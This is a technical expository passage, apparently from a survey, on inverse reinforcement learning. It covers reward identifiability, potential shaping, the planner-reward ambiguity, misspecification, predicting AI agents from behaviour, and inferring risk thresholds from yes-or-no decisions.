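Under the shaped reward, moving on still beats staying by 0.5 in room 2 and by 0.25 in room 1, as before. A perfect optimiser would therefore make the same choices under either reward, and a noisy agent would make them with the same probabilities. This is true even though the shaped reward seems to describe a robot that likes entering room 2, dislikes being there and dislikes leaving even more.

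Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for a noisy agent there are no other ambiguities. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of values v(s) the observer cares to write down, exactly one reward produces both:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

So the policy contains no information about the values. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions per state, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one potential per state. Magnac and Thesmar established the equivalent result for discrete choice models in 2002.

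Setting every v(s) to zero gives the reward log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the agent is more likely to take in state s. This reward fits any such policy perfectly, much like the utility function that AI Impacts wrote down for a twitching creature, so a perfect fit is not evidence that an observer has found the agent's goal.

### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, any reward that fits the behaviour is good enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every such reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, so even log π, used as the reward, ranks all policies correctly. The observer can also predict how the agent will respond to a known payment. If someone pays the robot 1 for each step it stays in room 2, the true and the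 shaped reward both imply that it will stop there, because the potentials cancel as before.

The potentials no longer cancel if the transitions change. Suppose the doors begin to stick and an attempt to move on succeeds only half the time. Under the true reward, a robot in room 2 should keep trying, which is worth 0.67, because staying is worth nothing. Under the shaped reward, trying until the door opens is worth −4.67 and staying for good is worth −4, so an observer relying on the shaped reward would wrongly expect the robot to give up. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. If the doors work but the discount factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the robot should again stop in room 2 under the shaped reward, but still move to room 3 under the true reward.

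The sticking doors cause trouble because the observer recorded a reward of −4 for trying to leave room 2, whether or not the agent got out. If the observer had recorded −4 when the agent left and −2 when it remained, the potentials would still cancel with the new transitions. Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers rewards of this form, which also depend on the next state, and it holds for any transitions as long as the discount factor is the same. The observer can't tell from choices in one environment which way of recording the reward is right.

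Some methods try to learn the potentials separately. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. One program learned to imitate the ant's walk by competing against a classifier that learned to tell the imitation from the original. When the experimenters disabled two of the legs, the imitation failed completely. A related method, adversarial IRL, splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential, and a disabled ant trained on that reward learned a new way to crawl. This suggests that a learned reward can transfer to a changed body, but Kang shows that the split is unique only if the reward depends on the state alone, the transitions are deterministic and suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

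Economists usually need to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied little, so past behaviour alone could not show what a tax cut would do, and researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. The survey also cites proofs that some such predictions hold for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, while others depend on the assumptions used to choose one.

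### Fixing one reward in each state

The ambiguity consists of one number per state, so knowing one reward per state removes it. Magnac and Thesmar therefore assumed that the observer knows the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In John Rust's study of bus engines, for example, the anchor action is replacing the engine.

Suppose the noisy robot leaves room 2 on 55% of occasions and stays on 45%, and the observer knows that staying earns 0 in rooms 1 and 2, and 1 in room 3. Room 3 is then worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The rest follows from the maximum-entropy formulas:

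- The value of room 2 is the value of staying minus log 0.45, so V₂ = 0 + 0.5 × V₂ + 0.80, and V₂ = 1.60.
- The value of moving on is V₂ + log 0.55 = 1.60 − 0.60 = 1.00.
- Of this, 0.5 × 2 = 1 comes from reaching room 3, so the immediate reward for moving on is 0.

This is the true reward. But if the observer wrongly believes that staying in room 2 earns −2, the same steps give the room a value of −2.40 and leaving it a reward of −4. They then give a reward of 2 for moving from room 1 into room 2. One wrong anchor therefore produces exactly the shaped reward, which fits the robot's behaviour as well as the true one.

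Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward with the assumed anchor fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can spoil predictions for new conditions. Both are correct. The observer can never disprove the anchor from the data, and so needs outside knowledge of it. The same is true of the looser condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, which requires only a known average reward in each state. In medicine, for instance, the averages could come from records of how patients fared under standard care. The observer then estimates the policy by ordinary classification and finds the reward by regression.

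The observer can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, as Ng and Russell did. For the noisy robot, this determines the three rewards up to a constant, because an added potential would make the rewards for staying and moving on differ within a room. However, the assumption rules out in advance any dislike of the act of moving.

### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer can also collect a different kind of evidence. Cao and colleagues consider two noisy agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They show that the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough. In exact terms, write γ and T for the discount factor and transition probabilities of one environment, and γ̃ and T̃ for those of the other. The condition concerns any functions w and w̃ of the state for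 which

w(s) − γ × expected w(next state under T) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × expected w̃(next state under T̃)

for every state and action. At least one of the two functions must be constant. If neither were, a potential in one environment could imitate a different potential in the other, and the two records together would still leave more than a constant open.

The robot's rooms meet the condition if the observer watches the robot with working doors and again with sticking doors. Watching two robots that share a reward but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25 also meets it. If no reward fits both records, the observer learns that the agents don't share a reward or don't choose in the assumed way. The observer could never learn this from one environment, because for any noisy policy there is some reward that fits it.

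In practice, it matters how different the environments are. When the doors stick half the time, the shaped reward undervalues by 1 an attempt to leave room 2, which visibly changes the robot's choices. If the doors stuck once in a hundred attempts, the error would be 0.02, and the observer would need a very long record to notice it. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, when the equations for the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

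Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) suggested letting the observer choose the environments. Suppose the reward depends only on the room, the robot is a perfect optimiser, and the observer already knows that it likes room 3 best and room 1 least. The observer puts it in room 2 with two options: stay for good, or go through a door that leads to room 3 for good with probability p and to room 1 for good otherwise. If the robot stays when p is 0.2 and goes when p is 0.3, its reward for room 2 lies 20% to 30% of the way from room 1's reward to room 3's. A trial at 0.25 would halve the interval. Repeated trials determine every reward up to an added constant and a change of scale. They cannot determine the scale because a perfect optimiser behaves the same when all its rewards double, whereas a noisy agent would become more consistent.

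A deadline can also help narrow down the reward within a single environment. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the agent's choices show how it compares the immediate rewards of its actions. One step earlier, its choices also reflect the reward at the last step. In 2021 Kuno Kim and three co-authors worked out when this is enough to recover the reward of a noisy agent, assuming deterministic transitions and a reward that stays the same over time. The agent must be able to reach every state, and its possible movements must not be locked into a regular cycle. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions.

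Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give an efficient test for whether an environment allows this. They applied it to an agent that moves for 15 steps on a 5 by 5 grid, where each move goes as intended 90% of the time. The reward was identifiable up to a constant when the agent could stay on the same square, but not when they removed that option. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that always changes square alternates between black and white. A bonus on every black square then adds the same amount to every path from a given start, so the agent's choices cannot reveal it.

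### Imperfect demonstrators and limited records

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly and that the agent follows the behavioural model. Recent work relaxes both assumptions. Some researchers compute the feasible set, which is every reward compatible with the behaviour, rather than selecting one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit ε on how far the total reward may fall short of the best possible. Each limit is a linear constraint on the reward, much like Ng and Russell's inequalities but with slack, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

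Another demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of its discounted time spent on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. If the earlier demonstrators covered ten combinations and the new one spends 30% of its discounted time on others, an ε below 0.03 is sufficient. The figure is so small because the theorem scales the rewards to add up to 1.

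One experiment tested the feasible-set method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The error of an inferred reward was the gap, measured under that reward, between its best policy and the truly optimal policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the pooled record, in which almost no one uses any given portal, so it infers that portals are not worth using. The feasible-set method does better because it treats each demonstrator's record as a separate constraint.

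The comparison depends on the limits ε, which an observer of unfamiliar agents may not know. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, and list this as a limitation. Their feasible set also includes a constant reward, as Ng and Russell's did. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse, which again requires knowledge from outside the record.

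*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) examines how much behaviour an observer needs to see when the agent is noisy and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Earlier bounds on how well IRL reproduces behaviour shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data improved them tenfold, while the new error bound improves a hundredfold. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can beat the new rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random transitions, it is still unknown whether any practical algorithm makes the best possible use of the data. These rates apply only to differences in reward that affect behaviour, so they do not help identify potentials.

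## When the observer is wrong about how the agent thinks

The methods for recovering a reward all assume something about how the agent chooses, such as noisy rationality. Without such an assumption, an observer cannot rule out any goal, even knowing what the agent would do in every situation.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into its reward function R and its planner p. The planner is whatever process turns the reward function into a policy, including all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π is the planner applied to the reward:

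π = p(R)

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its reward function R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the same policy.

Suppose Beth eats at the cafe every day and never at the donut store. Here are three pairs of planner and reward that fit.

| How Beth chooses | What she wants | What a helpful friend would do |
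|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best option | She likes the cafe better | Book her a table at the cafe |
| She always picks the worst option | She likes the donut store better | Take her to the donut store |
| She follows a fixed routine | Nothing | Nothing |

An agent that perfectly maximises R and an agent that perfectly minimises −R act the same way in every environment, because the option with the highest R also has the lowest −R. A similar equivalence holds for a planner with any mixture of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore always produce the same policy.

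Watching an agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity that potentials cause, but it does not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. All the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the policy predict the same behaviour, so an observer who only wants to forecast that behaviour can ignore the difference between them. Someone who wants to help the agent cannot. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

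### Whether simplicity can decide

A Beth who seeks out what she dislikes seems a needlessly complicated theory, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them down, which is called Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that a preference for short programs does not pick out the right pair:

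- Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
- A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to describe an agent that follows it without any goal.
- A few lines are also enough to describe a reward of 1 for every action in the policy and 0 for every other action, with a planner that takes whatever pays most at once. Putting a minus sign on both gives a third short program.
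- Two minus signs turn the true planner and reward into their exact opposites, so the truth and its opposite are about equally complex.

How much "a few lines" amounts to depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic steps are short, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. Even theories that are "about equally complex" can differ greatly in probability. If an observer halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of program, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter theory about 1,000 times as probable. However, the shorter theory may be false, and if it is, no observation of behaviour could correct the odds.

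The claim that the true pair is more complex than the simplest ones is a conjecture, and it is probably false for some agents. The shortest description of a strong chess program's moves is likely to be something like "search for moves that lead to checkmate", which already contains a planner and a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair for people is very complex. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include every such detail. Judgements about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change over time, which suggests that they contain information that isn't in the policy.

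That is plausible, but the problem of opposite signs doesn't depend on it. The chess program's moves also fit a program whose goal is to lose and which always picks the worst move for that goal, and this description is barely longer than the true one. Other definitions of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding a penalty for slow programs still leaves the false pairs among the simplest. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, but reply that two of the false pairs, each covering some of the situations, could be combined to give any balance of complexity between planner and reward.

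### Assumptions about mistakes

People judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For example, suppose the observer assumes that Beth gets more of what she wants than she would by choosing at random. This excludes the Beth who picks the worst option and the Beth who wants nothing. It doesn't exclude a perfectly rational Beth who wants to do whatever she does, so the observer has to restrict the possible rewards as well.

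A more detailed approach is to list the mistakes people are known to make. Evans and colleagues do this with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and infer the agent's weaknesses and preferences together. In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay. Suppose Beth values lunch at the cafe at 10 and donuts at 6. On the short route, she reaches the donut store after three minutes and the cafe after four.

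- When she sets out, the cafe is worth 10/5 = 2 to her and the donuts are worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the cafe.
- At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth 6 and the cafe is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in.
- If she foresees this, she can take a five-minute route that avoids the donut store. The cafe is then worth 10/6 = 1.67, which is better than donuts at 1.5.

With the exponential discounting of the standard models, the ratio between the two values would stay the same as Beth walked, so she would never change her mind. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees her eat donuts every day will infer that she likes them better. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting will also consider that she prefers the cafe, and can look for further evidence, such as whether she takes a detour or orders a cafe lunch in the morning. But this observer has still ruled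 out, by assumption, the perverse Beth who seeks out the worst option.

In what AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Real observers have neither, yet Christiano considers even this version wide open. He thinks researchers can solve a "very easy" version in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Those conditions don't hold for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

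Christiano's main argument is that an AI with a perfect model of an expert's behaviour can imitate the expert, mistakes included, but can't do better than the expert without knowing which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. More accurate prediction doesn't provide that knowledge. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs illustrate this, since they all predict behaviour perfectly but differ completely on which choices are mistakes.

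An observer may also have evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call fits both explanations, though her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it led her to call when she expected to win or when she expected to lose. This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to determine in a human brain.

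### Which errors are harmless

Most observers will use a simple behavioural model and accept that it is somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is safe. Suppose the observer assumes a behavioural model f, while the agent really follows a different model g. If R* is the true reward, an observer with unlimited data will settle on a reward R′ for which

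f(R′) = g(R*)

R′ would explain the behaviour perfectly if f were correct. Whether the error in f is harmless depends on how closely R′ must match R*. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, and a looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies. The table lists the errors each model tolerates.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
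|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | A wrong β | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Causal entropy maximisation | A wrong weight on entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description |
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not their ranking. An observer who assumes a β of 1 when the true value is 2 will infer rewards that are twice as large. The looser standard allows much more. For example, the observer will still learn which policy is best for a person who makes more mistakes in hard decisions than in easy ones. This works only if the person's most common choice is the best one, so it fails for Beth if she usually gives in to the donuts.

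None of these models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities if the observer insists on exactly the right optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in their previous study. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and values near 0.5 mean that they are almost unrelated. In every environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one. The same is true of an error in the transition probabilities.

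An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward with the wrong sign. Suppose an agent can borrow 90 now and repay 100 one step later, has a discount factor of 0.9, and slightly dislikes being in debt, which it experiences as a reward of −0.5. Borrowing is worth 90 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 100 = −0.5 to the agent, so with a β of 1 it borrows 38% of the time. The observer knows the sums of money and wants to learn how the agent feels about debt, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, which makes the discounted repayment 91 instead of 90. To explain why the agent borrows as often as it does, the observer has to conclude that it enjoys being in debt, with a reward of +0.5. If this inferred reward is then used with the agent's real discount factor, the loan looks worth taking, although the agent would rather avoid it.

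If the loan were 9 now for 10 later, the same mistake would change the inferred feeling about debt only from −0.5 to −0.4. The size of the change is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the amount of reward moved from one time to another. Potential shaping can move any amount, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe in every case.

Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious. An agent that picks one of two options 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like an agent that picks it 49.9% of the time, but has the opposite preference. Considering only rewards above some minimum size does not exclude such cases, because a large reward can still give the agent hardly any reason to choose one action over another.

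Skalse and Abate point out that these theorems are about the worst case. A single reward function can break a guarantee, even if the method works well for most others. An observer who knows something about the reward may therefore be safer than the theorems suggest. For example, if only one transition in the environment earns any reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. The observer then has to be right that only one transition earns reward, instead of being right about the discount factor.

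### Confidence in a wrong answer

An observer with a wrong model can also become more certain of a false conclusion as the evidence grows. Suppose Beth prefers the cafe but passes the donut store on her way there and gives in to temptation on 70% of days. The observer assumes noisy rationality with a β of 2 and considers two goals, under which the cafe is worth 1 more or 1 less to her than the donut store. As before, each lunch changes the odds by a factor of 7.4. After ten days with seven donut lunches, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. After 30 days at the same rate, they are about 26 billion to 1.

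When none of the observer's hypotheses is true, Bayes' rule still shifts all the probability, under fairly broad conditions, to the hypotheses closest to the real frequencies. The statistician Robert Berk described this result in 1966. The closest hypotheses are the ones that make the data most probable on average. The donut goal predicts donuts on 88% of days and the cafe goal predicts them on 12%. The true figure is 70%, so the probability shifts to the donut goal.

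After a few months, a careful observer would notice that Beth chooses donuts on 70% of days, not the predicted 88%. But an observer who also estimates the strength of her preference could conclude that the donut store is worth 0.42 more to her than the cafe, and the model would then predict donuts on exactly 70% of days. Because the fit is perfect, watching more lunches on the same route will never reveal the mistake. A different kind of choice might, such as the order she places in the morning. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate behavioural models reduced errors of this kind.

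### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

The observer may know what the agent wants and how it chooses, but not what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this case for AI systems. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs. The observer can see the utility the agent obtains, which lies between 0 and 1, and wants to predict its decisions in a new environment.

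Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model, which is a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden influences. Such a model gives a prediction for what would happen if someone fixed one of the variables from outside. The main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about how often each result follows each decision there:

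P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, P_d for their real probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities the agent believes in. It is reasonable to assume that P̂_d matches P_d if the agent has trained in the environment for a long time. The agent does not need to understand why the results occur, and agents with different explanations for the results may expect different things once the environment changes.

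The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to the agent's beliefs about the new environment. An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative has a positive gap over it under every set of beliefs that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability would be enough for safety if the decisions ruled out were the dangerous ones.

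Theorem 1 covers new environments in which someone fixes a variable Z at a value z. If the agent has no other information about the case in front of it, the observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) − (E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

The left side is the lowest possible preference gap of d over d*. P_d(z) is the share of cases in the original environment in which Z already had the value z when the agent took decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. Fixing Z changes nothing in those cases, so the agent knows what to expect. In the remaining cases the agent could believe anything, so the formula assumes a utility of 0 for d and 1 for d*.

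When the agent also sees some context c before it decides, such as a patient's age, the condition becomes

w_d × E_d[Y | c,z] − (w_d* × E_d*[Y | c,z] + 1 − w_d*) > 0

Here the weight w_d replaces P_d(z). It is the share of cases under decision d with both z and c, divided by 1 minus the share with z but not c. This allows for the possibility that every case where Z had another value would show context c once Z was fixed. If no decision meets the condition, then for any given decision, some beliefs that fit the data make it the best one and others make it worse than another.

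### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues apply the theorem to an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart in advance. Blood pressure has two levels, A and B.

| Type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no | yes |
| 2 | B | no | yes |
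| 3 | B | yes | no |
| 4 | A | yes | yes |
| 5 | B | no | no |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded AI prefers treatment 1. Now suppose the AI must treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at A.

The second drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4. Treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 when averaged over the whole population. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and the AI has never seen them with blood pressure A. It might believe that only treatment 1 would work for them, or that only treatment 0 would. The total advantage of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

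So the lowest possible preference gap is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data and lead to opposite choices. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% of them and treatment 0 for 80%.

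The observer could rule out treatment 0 if the new environment were similar enough to the old one. If more than two thirds of patients had blood pressure A to begin with, and the treatments worked equally often among them, the known advantage of treatment 1 would outweigh anything the AI could believe about the other patients. Data from additional environments in which the AI is grounded can also narrow the range.

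The formula does not depend on how often the AI chose each treatment. The range is narrower than −1 to 1 only because the observer knows what happened after each treatment and assumes that the AI has learned it. Unlike the frequency of those past choices, a decision in the new environment would narrow the range further. If the AI gave treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, its preference gap for treatment 1 could not be above zero, so the range would shrink to between −0.4 and 0.

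The observer can conclude less when it knows less. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, then regardless of the data, any preference gap from −1 to 1 is possible. If the probabilities in its beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the lowest possible gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88.

The observer may also be wrong to think that the AI is pursuing the patients' health as the records measure it. Suppose the AI has its own measure, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded one is good. The lowest gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, both fall to −1, and the AI's record provides no information about which treatment it will choose.

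## Recovering a threshold from yes-or-no decisions

A reward function for a whole environment has many unknown parts. But when an agent repeatedly chooses between going ahead and holding back, and is unsure only whether going ahead would do harm, its objective can be described by one number, its risk threshold. An observer can then learn a lot from each decision if they know how large the agent thought the risk was.

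### The stakes behind a threshold

Suppose a rocket operator decides each week whether to launch or postpone. Let L be the cost of launching a rocket that fails, and B the cost of postponing a launch that would have succeeded, each compared with the right decision. If the operator puts the probability of failure at p, launching has an expected cost of p × L and postponing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Launching is at least as good as postponing when p × L ≤ (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

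p ≤ B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the operator's threshold. A threshold of 1% means that L is 99 times B, so the operator would accept 99 needless postponements to avoid one failed launch. Thresholds of 0.1%, 5% and 20% imply ratios of L to B of 999, 19 and 4.

The formula comes from medicine. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the first derivation to Pauker and Kassirer (1975), who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Their answer was harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is the treatment's harm to a healthy patient and benefit is its benefit to a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

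An observer can also use the formula to infer from a known threshold how an agent weighs benefit against harm. The American Society of Clinical Oncology has recommended considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over five years exceeds 1.66%. If the society chose this figure to do patients the most good, it must value the benefit at about 59 times the harm. But Dominitz and Manski point out that guidelines commonly apply one conventional threshold to everyone, although the best threshold depends on each patient's stakes. The figure may therefore reflect convention more than anyone's weighing of benefit and harm.

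The observer also has to know which event the agent's probability refers to. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, try to explain why thresholds calculated from the formula often look implausibly different from the ones doctors use. Suppose a disease seriously harms 25% of the people who have it. A drug prevents 80% of that harm, but does equally serious harm to 2% of the people who take it. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.25), or 10%. If the doctor is instead estimating the probability of the harm itself, such as a new blood clot, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. An observer who mistakes this probability of harm for a probability of disease will think that a doctor who treats at 2.5% gives the drug's side effects only a quarter of their proper weight.

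An observer can also go wrong by assuming a single threshold when the agent has a third option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) lets the doctor order a test, which splits the single threshold into two. The doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once when it is above the higher one, and test in between. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) gives figures for pneumonia in intensive care. The doctor would treat above a 20% probability if no test were available, but with a test available, the doctor withholds treatment below 12% and treats at once only above 64%.

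An observer who records only whether treatment starts at once would put this doctor's threshold at 64%. That would imply that treating a healthy patient is 1.8 times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, when the doctor actually considers it a quarter as bad. Likewise, a rocket operator that postpones a launch to inspect a valve may be willing to accept the current risk if it had to decide now.

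*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers agents that collect evidence until they are confident enough to choose. The observer watches the agent in several environments and sets the cost of each observation the agent makes at 1. The observer then compares the expected costs of threshold rules to check whether the agent's rules could be optimal.

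### What each decision rules out

Suppose the observer starts by assigning equal probability to four possible values of the operator's threshold: 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The table shows how these probabilities change, first when the observer can see the operator's risk estimate and then when the estimate is hidden.

| What the observer sees | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
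| A launch at a risk of 0.5% | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| That launch, then a postponement at 3% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Only a launch, estimate hidden | 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Only a postponement, estimate hidden | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

An operator with a threshold of 0.1% would not have launched at 0.5%, but an operator with any of the other three thresholds would have. The launch therefore rules out 0.1% and leaves the other three equally likely. Another launch at 0.5% or less would add no information, because an operator with any of the remaining thresholds would certainly launch. The postponement at 3% rules out 5% and 20%, which leaves only 1%.

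The observer reaches certainty after two decisions only because there were just four candidate thresholds. If the threshold could be any number, the same decisions would only narrow it to between 0.5% and 3%, so a failed launch could be anywhere from 32 to 199 times as bad as a needless postponement.

Repetition helps a little if the operator sometimes slips. Suppose it has a one in ten chance, independently each time, of doing the opposite of what its threshold requires. The probability that its threshold is 0.1% is then 3.6% after one launch at 0.5%, and 0.4% after a second. The extra launches show that the first was probably not a slip, but they don't help to distinguish between thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20%.

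Suppose the observer cannot see the operator's estimate and knows only that it was equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. An operator with a threshold of 0.1% would never launch, one with a threshold of 1% would launch half the time, and the other two would always launch. The likelihoods of a launch are 0, ½, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 20%, 40% and 40%.

If the operator had a new, independent estimate each week, ten launches in a row would reduce the probability that the threshold is 1% to about 0.05%. But the observer could never tell a 5% threshold from a 20% one, because the operator's estimate never falls between them.

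### How many decisions an observer needs

Laidlaw and Russell work out how quickly decisions of this kind reveal a threshold in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). They call the problem inverse decision theory, a name from earlier work on doctors' treatment decisions. The observer sees the information in each case and the agent's decision, and can calculate the true risk from that information. The agent calculates the same risk and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

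Laidlaw and Russell first show that a cost function with four entries is equivalent to a single cut-off. Suppose the operator has the following costs.

| | The rocket would succeed | The rocket would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 109 |
| Postpone | 1 | 10 |

If the rocket is faulty, the operator bears a cost of at least 10 whatever it does, so that 10 cannot affect its decision. Only the differences within each column matter, and these are 1 and 99, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The overall scale of the costs stays unknown, as with any perfect optimiser.

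To find the threshold within a margin ε, the observer needs to see at least one case that lies within ε below it and one that lies within ε above it. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that each of these two ranges contains a share of at least p_c × ε of all cases. The chance that m independent cases all miss one of the ranges is at most exp(−m × p_c × ε). To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it is enough to observe

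m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where log is the natural logarithm.

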